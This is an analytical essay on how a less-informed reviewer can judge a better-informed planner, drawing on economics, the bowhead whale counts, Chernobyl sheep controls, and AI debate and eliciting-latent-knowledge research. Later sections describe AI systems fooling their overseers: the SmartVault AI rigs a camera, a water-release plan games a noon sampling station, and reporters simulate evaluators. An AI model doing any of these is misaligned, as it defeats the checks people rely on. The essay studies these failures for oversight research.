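Each of them would conclude that the mine stays under the limit of 250, and both would be wrong. Neither has the better model, because one model ranks above another only if it is at least as accurate on every question. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way, so mathematicians would call the ordering partial. The plan-specific version of the argument has the same problem, because the plan depends on both facts.

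### When only the planner is informed

Organisations often give the right to decide to people who know less than their subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever their divisions propose.

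In Aghion and Tirole's model, a planner and a reviewer face at least three possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Each can pay to investigate, and learns either what every project would yield or nothing at all. Some projects would be so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. Let r be the reviewer's chance of becoming informed and a the planner's. The reviewer's favourite project is worth B to her, and the planner's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the planner is informed, she approves his. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, she can therefore expect

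r × B + (1 − r) × a × αB.

Suppose B is 100, r is 30%, a is 80% and α is 0.6. The reviewer can expect 30 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 60, or 63.6. If she rejected every project she didn't understand, she would get only 30. So when she is uninformed, she does best to approve whatever the planner proposes, which gives him real authority even though she could overrule him.

She gets this result without judging the plan. This assumes that the planner's favourite project is never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that the result changes if one of the projects he might propose would harm her. Even if she is uninformed, she should then withhold approval until he gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project, provided she can check that evidence.

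The mine is a project of this kind. An official who knows nothing about the rock may still know what share of past mines broke the limit. If that share is below the break-even point of 20%, she does better on average by approving every application than by refusing them all. If it is above 20%, she should refuse any company that doesn't supply convincing evidence. Her default should therefore depend on the companies' record and on how bad a mistake would be.

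Checking more carefully takes the reviewer's time and also gives the planner less reason to do his own research, which affects the choice only when she is uninformed. If she raises her chance of being informed from 30% to 80%, his research matters in 20% of cases instead of 70%. He may also withhold facts that would help her investigate, if he expects to do better when she stays uninformed. An overloaded reviewer approves more projects that are bad for her, but her subordinates take more initiative. Aghion and Tirole show that she may lose or gain overall.

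### Knowledge of time and place

In Aghion and Tirole's model, anyone who learns anything about the projects learns everything, so the model doesn't cover a company and an official who each know half of what matters. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge is nearly always divided in this way in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), his case against running a whole economy by a central plan. He granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. But he thought people also need "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Almost everybody knows some facts of this kind that nobody else does.

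Hayek didn't think a central office could solve the problem by collecting more statistics. To produce statistics, officials have to group things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide whether a plan works. The agency's form has this defect because it divides rock only into ore and waste. Circumstances also change from day to day, so a report may be out of date by the time it arrives. Even an AI system that understands rivers better than any hydrologist can't account for the farmers' pumps unless they appear in its data or somebody mentions them.

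Hayek also recognised that the "man on the spot" knows too little about the rest of the economy, but he thought a little extra information would be enough. If tin becomes scarce, its users see the price rise and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. In the terms of value equivalence, the price is a very coarse model that is good enough for one kind of decision. It works for tin because people trade tin, but an official can't look up a price that reflects how much sulfide is in the east wall of a pit.

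In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott collected examples of what happens when planners do without local knowledge. In one, German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, to make timber yields easier to measure and predict. The first crop grew well on soil that the old forest had built up, but later crops did much worse. The foresters' tables left out the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers had got from the old forest.

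The decline took so long to appear that the villagers probably couldn't have predicted it either, though they could have told the foresters what would be lost. Besides ignorance, Scott blamed the imbalance of power. In his account, the worst schemes happened where an authoritarian government was very confident in its designs and the people affected were too weak to resist. Those people often knew something important about the plan but had no power to reject it.

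### The bowhead whale counts

In Alaska, the people affected by a plan disputed one of its factual assumptions, and scientists then tested who was right. Iñupiat hunters on the north coast catch bowhead whales, which migrate past each spring along leads, strips of open water between the ice attached to the shore and the drifting pack ice. Commercial whalers had killed more than 19,000 bowheads in the region between 1848 and 1915. By the 1970s, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) feared that the hunters might kill the rest.

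Tillman, in *Introduction*, a 1980 overview by the director of a US government laboratory, reports the evidence the IWC had. Hunters landed about 10 whales a year between 1945 and 1969, but about 30 a year from 1970 to 1977. In 1977 they landed 29 and struck another 82 that escaped, some of which must have died. Observers on the ice counted 352 whales passing Point Barrow in 1976 and 327 in 1977, or 762 and 715 after allowing for the hours when nobody was watching. The IWC's scientists estimated the population at 1,300, with a range of 600 to 2,000, which was 7% to 11% of what they believed it had been before commercial whaling. The IWC banned the hunt in June 1977.

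According to Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports Indigenous peoples, this was the first the hunters had heard of the IWC's concern. They formed their own commission, insisted that the estimate was too low and called for better studies. In December the IWC replaced the ban with a quota for 1978 of 12 whales landed or 18 struck, whichever came first.

According to Huntington (2000), in *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science*, the count assumed that every whale passed within sight of the observers and that the whales stopped migrating when the ice closed the lead. The hunters disputed both assumptions because they had seen whales when travelling over the ice with the lead closed and when crossing the open lead by boat to the pack ice. North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes Harry Brower Sr., a senior whaling captain: "There are a lot of bowheads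 out there that the scientists aren't counting."

In the early 1980s, researchers added underwater microphones and aerial surveys to the count. The microphones picked up whales travelling while the lead was closed, some as far as 20 km from the edge of the ice. The whales were breathing through cracks or breaking thin ice with their heads. Flights far offshore showed that the migration was much wider than the lead. Earlier counts from the ice had produced estimates of 2,000 to 3,000 whales, and Huntington reports that the new methods raised them to between 6,000 and 8,000. The IWC increased the quota.

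Real growth can't explain most of that rise. North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census* estimates 16,892 whales for 2011 and growth rates of 3.4% to 3.7% a year. If the population had grown by 3.5% a year since 1977, it would have started at about 5,200, four times the IWC's estimate.

The error was large enough to affect the decision. If every whale the hunters struck in 1977 died, they killed 8.5% of a population of 1,300, but only about 2% of a population of 5,200. A herd that can grow by about 3.5% a year would shrink at the higher rate and probably not at the lower one. The scientists had also understated their uncertainty, since the top of their range was less than half of 5,200. They knew that observers might have missed whales, because Tillman lists several ways this could have happened, including migration through leads farther offshore, but they didn't know how many.

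The hunters had no estimate that could have satisfied the IWC. They knew where and when to look, while the scientists had microphones and the statistics to turn sightings into an estimate. Craig George, a biologist who worked on the census for decades, told the Anchorage Daily News (2022) that the census would have been impossible without the whaling captains. KTOO's *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales* (2025) describes how the two groups still work together, and the bowhead population seems to be rising.

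### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government suddenly banned farmers there and in some other areas from moving or slaughtering sheep. Scientists expected contamination to fall far enough within three weeks to lift the ban, but the government then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) uses interviews with the farmers to examine what went wrong.

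The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so plants can't take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays available to plant roots. Sheep ate the contaminated plants and the caesium kept returning to the soil and grass, so the restrictions lasted far longer than anyone had predicted. Wearne (2012) reports in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, written for Britain's Food Standards Agency, that 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in North Wales were still under some restriction 26 years later, out of 9,800 originally.

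The farmers didn't know how caesium behaves in peat either, but they knew their sheep and their land, and predicted better than the scientists on those subjects. In one experiment, the scientists spread different concentrations of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and tested the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

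Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Every hill farmer knew there was very little of this grass and that the whole year's work depended on saving it. One said that the extra lambs would reduce it "to a desert in days". The farmers judging the plan understood very little of the science behind it, but they could see it would fail, because it required more grass than the valleys had.

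Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists rejected this because of the ratio between two forms of caesium. One form decays much faster than the other, so the ratio was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in typical material from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

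The farmers were therefore right to doubt what they had been told, but not all their reasoning was sound. Some pointed out that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers drifted onto the same hills where the contamination was worst. Others thought the authorities had known the truth all along. Much of their suspicion came from the secrecy that had surrounded the fire, which was a good reason to distrust official assurances but couldn't show how much caesium had come from each source.

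Some ecologists told Wynne that their knowledge, like that of local people, had gone unused. They said they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government at the time. If so, the government could have avoided its worst mistake by consulting a different group of scientists. Wynne interprets the dispute largely as a matter of trust and social identity. *Woolly thinking in the field*, in Times Higher Education, questioned that reading. The fenced plots and the grazing advice failed whether or not his interpretation is right.

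### When local people are wrong

Huntington, who has worked with Alaskan hunters for years, warns that "unquestioning acceptance" of traditional knowledge is as foolish as unquestioning rejection. He thinks people should examine it as they would any other information. North Slope Borough lists several other claims by hunters that surveys later confirmed, for example that some bowheads spend the summer near Barrow instead of continuing east. But the list doesn't include claims that turned out to be false, so it doesn't show how often the hunters are right.

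People affected by a plan also have interests of their own. The whale hunters wanted a larger quota, and Tillman suspected that some of them had under-reported lost whales once they realised why officials were asking. When the Food Standards Agency proposed to lift the last sheep controls in 2012, a number of farmers, mostly in Wales, objected. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers wouldn't believe it and would stop buying Welsh lamb. That concern was legitimate, but an official would have been wrong to treat their opposition as evidence about radiation.

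A reviewer can deal with both problems if local people's claims have consequences that somebody else can observe. If Brower was right, microphones would pick up whales under the ice, and they did. The IWC therefore didn't have to decide whether he was honest or whether his interest in the quota had influenced him. A claim that a new road would ruin the character of a village is much harder to check this way.

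People may also know present conditions well without knowing how a project would change them. In Zhu's terms, they know the state of the world but not its dynamics. A farmer beside the river can tell the agency how low the water gets in August, which corrects a number in the mixing formula, but years of watching the river haven't taught him what happens to sulfide rock when a company digs it up. The distinction isn't always clear. The Cumbrian farmers had never taken part in a bentonite trial but still predicted how it would go wrong. They could do so because the plan depended on how sheep behave behind a fence, which they already knew.

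Local people can also point out connections that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. When Huntington was interviewing hunters about beluga whales, they started talking about beavers, and he couldn't see why. An elder explained that beavers dam the streams where salmon spawn, and belugas eat salmon. Huntington didn't know which questions to ask, which is the difficulty Wentworth described, but here the people without scientific training were the ones who knew.

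The whales and the sheep are famous because the experts were embarrassingly wrong. Cases where local people raised a false alarm get less attention, so such stories can't show how much local knowledge is usually worth. Wai Fung Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) is better evidence because it compares well over a hundred irrigation systems, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. The farmers' systems were generally in better repair, got more water to the fields at the far end of the canals and produced larger harvests.

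Some of the agency's engineering also had unintended effects. Farmers near the source of a canal traditionally needed help from those at the far end to rebuild simple dams of stone and brushwood after floods, and in return they had to share the water. A permanent concrete dam needed less rebuilding, so the farmers near the source had less reason to share. The engineers could predict how water would flow through the new dam, but not how the dam would change the arrangement between the farmers.

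Lam compared who runs a system, though, not who reviews a plan for one. Farmers who run their own canal know it well, but they also lose their crops if it fails, while an agency's staff keep their salaries. Some of the farmers' success may therefore come from stronger incentives rather than better knowledge. The agency also tended to take on larger systems, which are harder to manage. Lam allowed for differences in size and terrain, but nobody had assigned the systems to farmers or officials at random.

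## Whether the planner's explanations help a weaker reviewer

A reviewer who lacks a fact can also get it from the planner. The official who assumed 1,500 mg of sulfate per litre of mine water would have reached the right answer if the company had told her about the sulfide-rich band of rock. Premise 5 of the argument would then have been false for this permit, because she would have predicted what would happen to the river as well as the company did while knowing far less about mining.

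An explanation helps a weaker reviewer only if it gives her the part of the planner's model that the plan depends on, in a form she can check. If she can't check it, the planner can talk her into a bad plan as easily as a good one. Separately, the explanation may not match what the planner really predicts.

### The smallest correction that justifies a plan

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the reviewer's model. They start with a plan that is the cheapest way to reach a goal according to the planner's model, but not according to hers. Every correction has to agree with the planner's model. The explanation is complete if, in her corrected model,

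cost of this plan = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal.

A program then searches for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

One example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. It may topple if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised, so it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to a person who doesn't know this. Her model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling her only the first fact makes the robot's plan optimal in her model.

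A later correction could undo that explanation, however. If she learned that the torso must be down, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she would think the plan had left out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction from the planner's model can undo it. Telling her at the start that tucking the arm lowers the torso would make this one monotonic.

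The same method works for the mine. Suppose the company wants to build a treatment plant on a meadow to remove half the sulfate from the mine water. The official would rather keep the meadow, and she calculates that the river will have only 186 mg of sulfate per litre without the plant. The company's model may differ from hers in hundreds of ways, but the company has to correct only one of her numbers. If the mine water contains 2,500 mg per litre instead of the 1,500 she assumed, the river will have 286 without the plant and 161 with it.

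The method assumes that the planner knows the reviewer's model, and that the reviewer, once she has the corrections, can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. It therefore helps a reviewer who lacks facts more than one who lacks time. It also moves her model towards the planner's even where the planner is wrong, though Chakraborti and colleagues allow for her to argue back and correct the planner.

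There may also be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the reviewer guides the explanation by adding constraints to the problem. The official could ask what the company would do if it had to leave the meadow alone, and compare that plan with the original.

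### When an interested planner's statements are informative

A company that wants a permit may offer only the corrections that help its case. Economists have found that what a reviewer can learn from such a company depends on whether she can verify what it tells her.

Suppose mine water contains 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 or 2,500 mg of sulfate per litre, each equally likely, and an agency charges a fee that rises with the level it expects. Each company has a laboratory certificate that it can show or withhold but can't forge. If the agency assumed the average of 1,500 whenever a company stayed silent, companies at 500 and 1,000 would show their certificates to get a lower fee. The average among silent companies would then be 2,000, so a company at 1,500 would show its certificate too. That would raise the average to 2,250, so a company at 2,000 would do the same. Only a company at 2,500 would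 have no reason to show its certificate, so the agency could infer its level from its silence.

The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of disclosure in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). The reasoning works only if the official knows that the company has a certificate. If half of all companies have never tested their water, a company may be silent because it has no result to report. She should then expect about 1,700 from a silent company, and companies at 2,000 and 2,500 do better by saying nothing. She also has to know what to ask for. An official who has never heard of sulfide-rich rock won't be suspicious when an application doesn't mention it.

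In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and John Roberts asked whether rival interested parties could make up for this. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons well about people's motives and knows which facts matter and what each party wants. If she doesn't, competition is generally not enough. But it can make up for some or all of her ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side wants to reveal what the other would like to hide. Farmers downstream, for instance, would happily tell the official about their pumps, but they can't tell her about the rock in the east wall unless somebody lets them see the borehole logs.

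The reviewer learns less when nobody can verify the planner's claims. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an informed party whose interests differ from the listener's will in effect reveal only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose the right size for a treatment plant is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company always wants a plant 10 smaller than the right size. If the official believed exact figures, the company would always understate them. But she can believe the company if it reports only whether the right size is below or above 70, and she would then build a plant of size 35 if it is below and 85 if it is above.

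To see why, suppose the right size is 69. The company wants 59, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully reports "below 70". If the right size is 71, it wants 61, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully reports "above 70". If the company wanted a plant 25 or more below the right size, she could learn nothing from its reports. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is useless when they want exactly opposite things.

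*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats evidence that nobody can fake and talk in which lying carries no penalty as two extremes of a continuum. Real explanations usually fall between them. A company can lie to an agency, for example, but may pay a fine if somebody finds out.

All of these results assume that the reviewer understands what she is told, so they don't help the official who misunderstood limestone.

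### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested how people use an AI adviser's explanations. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers adapted from an exam guide or wrote themselves.

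On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the standard explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned to distrust the AI because its mistakes were easy to see.

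The researchers had written a plausible argument for every option in the logic questions, including the wrong ones, so reading an argument gave people little evidence of whether the answer was correct. Confident wording can also mislead people, even without an argument. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated the risk that a model would state a wrong answer confidently and a person would rely on it. The risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a less accurate model.

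Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the AI's answer. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments and classified five as cases where the explanation let people check. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed such a gain that was clearly due to the explanation. This pattern is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were published.

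In one of the five, an AI says whether a maze has a way through, and a person who sees its route can trace it much faster than she could find one. An explanation she can check makes even a poor adviser useful. If she can classify half of a set of images correctly on her own, and the AI classifies only 10% correctly but she can always tell which ones, she can accept those answers and judge the rest herself. She will then be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time.

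The maze would be harder if it had three exits and the AI had to say which was nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing only the route to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, since the person would still have to find the other two routes herself. Showing the shortest route to each exit would help.

Forecasts are even harder to check. Fok and Weld's list includes predictions of stock prices and of whether defendants would reoffend, and explanations produced no gain in any of these tasks. The outcome depends partly on things that neither the AI nor the person can observe. Explanations can still help by making part of the check easier. The company could give rock samples from the east wall to the official, who could send them to her own laboratory. That would help her far more than a chart of which inputs had most influenced the company's fifty-year forecast.

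### Listening to two advisers

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand how reliable an AI is and those that make people weigh the evidence themselves. In debate, which is of the second kind, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or weaker AI judges which is right. Irving and others, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

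Khan and others (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Kenton and others (2024) found smaller gains, or none, when the judge could see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that some of the earlier gains may have come from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better. If so, debate would help an official who hasn't seen the borehole logs more than one who has misunderstood them.

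More recent studies have tested people who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments, using little-known developments in science and technology. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was right.

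| Study and judges | Correct before debate | After | Correct before hearing one adviser | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 84.4% | 76.6% |

Debate made people more accurate, but they were still often wrong. Carro and colleagues' judges chose correctly 57.6% of the time, which isn't far above chance because they had only two options. When groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the question with each other did not improve their accuracy further.

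In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in only 49.3% of them. This setup may make debate look better than it is, because the adviser often had to argue for something false. A company's advisers may be wrong less often, but they may also be better at hiding their errors.

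Results for AI judges vary by model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after debate, but the drop could have been due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out what makes the difference by having one model solve programming or logic problems and argue for its answer to a judge, while a critic was free to agree or disagree. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the first model, and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said instead of summarising it. In those cases, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting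 many more right ones. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer still has to be able to check an objection, even if she would never have thought of it.

The judge's ability also affects which format works best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this method raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones, who could apparently learn more from watching the advisers argue. A weak judge who relies on the advisers' agreement has little protection if both make the same mistake or collude.

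Critics can exploit a judge too. In early trials, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words largely solved this, but could prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake clearly.

In nearly all these experiments, the judge had to decide whether a statement was true or a solution was correct. None of the debates was about what an untried plan would do to a river, a market or a city. Programming comes closest, since a judge can work out what a program will do by following exact rules. The debates are therefore much better evidence about conveying known facts to a judge than about helping a judge assess forecasts.

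### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In principle, a debate can settle a complicated question by narrowing it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI that writes a large program and another that reviews it. The reviewing AI says a certain function returns the wrong value. The two trace the function until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the program.

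Having a critic check the planner's explanation fails if the critic can't find the flaw, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a planner claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The planner divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both sides know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

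Errors can be hard to find in arguments outside mathematics too. When people debated physics questions in experiments around 2020, dishonest debaters could often construct arguments that were wrong somewhere but seemed sound at every step. A company could similarly defend a fifty-year forecast with 200 plausible claims about rock, rain and pumps. An expert who has seen similar forecasts fail may be sure that one of the claims is false without knowing which. If the official reviewing the forecast checks ten claims at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the false one. She also can't just take the expert's word, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound forecast.

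An AI may not be able to write out its whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the critic be uncertain. The planner, whom they call Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The critic, Bob, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to say which is false. Alice can then pick a claim and bet that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one.

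Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but says that one must be false, so Alice's overall claim fails. If she picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of 0. Making the flaw hard to find doesn't help her, because she can't find it either.

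Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can defend himself against a dishonest Alice in this way, on average, without needing vastly more computing power than she has. The method is practical only if Alice divides each claim into no more than a few parts, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

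A drawback of the method is that honest planners can be sure of winning only if their argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. If a conclusion needs all of three claims to be true, ρ is 3. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is only 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective, where the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4.

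Plans often have many essential steps, and a plan that fails if any of its eight steps fails has a ρ of 8. With two levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ³. This minimum is about 0.3 when ρ is 1.5 but only 0.002 when ρ is 8, which is a very weak training signal. If every available argument for a good plan is too unstable, the method rejects the plan. Rejecting a good plan is safer than approving a bad one, but an agency that used this method might refuse many good mines.

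Debate also relies on a person to judge the final claim correctly, and the official who misunderstood limestone would pick the wrong side if that claim were about limestone.

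## Getting the planner to report what it actually predicts

The official who misunderstood limestone wouldn't need any chemistry if she could read the planner's own forecast for the river. She could compare the amount of sulfate the planner expects with the limit of 250 mg per litre. Premise 2 of the argument, that a reviewer must predict a plan's consequences, would then be false.

Researchers can record every number in an AI planner's calculations, though they can't look inside a company's engineers to see what they expect. A planner that chooses plans by their predicted results must represent those results somehow. The hard part is turning that representation into answers that a reviewer can trust. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), gave this problem its name.

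### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond by operating many complicated devices. The system includes a predictor that forecasts what a camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecast videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast gets a high rating.

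People can't follow the most complicated sequences of actions, so they have to judge by the video. The search may therefore settle on a sequence that tampers with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. Extra cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough system might find a way around them too.

The mine could have the same problem. Suppose an AI system plans when to release the mine's water, and people judge its plans by the readings forecast for a station that samples the river at noon. A steady release of 100 litres a second would give 186 mg of sulfate per litre. If the mine stored its water by day and released 200 litres a second for twelve hours each night, the river would reach 305 mg per litre during the release. By noon the polluted water would have flowed past the station, and the sample would contain only the natural 40 mg per litre. A search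 for the lowest readings would therefore select the illegal plan.

People who see only part of what happened are easy to mislead, as the experiments on training for approval showed. But the predictor's calculations contain what the people missed, since it could hardly forecast the picture from a rigged camera without representing the rigging in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a "reporter" that uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond would still be in the room. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the diamond would disappear.

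### Two reporters that give the same training answers

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and reward it for being right. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the actions and the video would conclude, and reports that.

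| Situation | A person's conclusion | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | Still there | Gone | Still there |

People can correctly label cases where the diamond is untouched or openly stolen, but both reporters get those cases right. Training rewards a reporter for matching the labels, so these cases don't favour either reporter, however many are added. Only the hidden theft separates the two, and people can't label it correctly because they don't know it happened. If they include one by accident, they will label it "still there", which rewards the human simulator and penalises the direct translator.

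*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this reasoning into a theorem. The theorem covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour and has no preference among agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, such training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

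The theorem shows that perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often training would go wrong. It also assumes that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, but a real AI system may use concepts that people don't have. A solution would need either training questions that the two reporters answer differently or a reason other than its answers to favour the translator.

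### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested both approaches on paper. One player proposes a training method, and another looks for a conceivable case in which it would produce the wrong reporter. They reject a method after one such case, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers for training the reporter. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one. An observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 could answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

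Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary, unlike the model of human reasoning, gets longer as the predictor gets more complicated. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or physical fields, defining "a person in the room" may take an enormous number of steps. At some point the translator becomes more complicated than the simulator, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

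These counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, not that they usually would. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case. A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), exposes a model to oversight of varying quality during training, then tries to elicit the answers an ideal evaluator would want. It still depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any it has encountered.

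### Recovering answers that a model doesn't give

Experimenters often use a probe, a small program that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a model. A common measure of its accuracy is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to follow a false rule when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79 at identifying the right answers. Probes trained to match Bob's answers scored 0.53, and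 probes trained and tested on Alice's scored 0.87. The method recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores, or 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. The models evidently still represented much of the truth while giving false answers.

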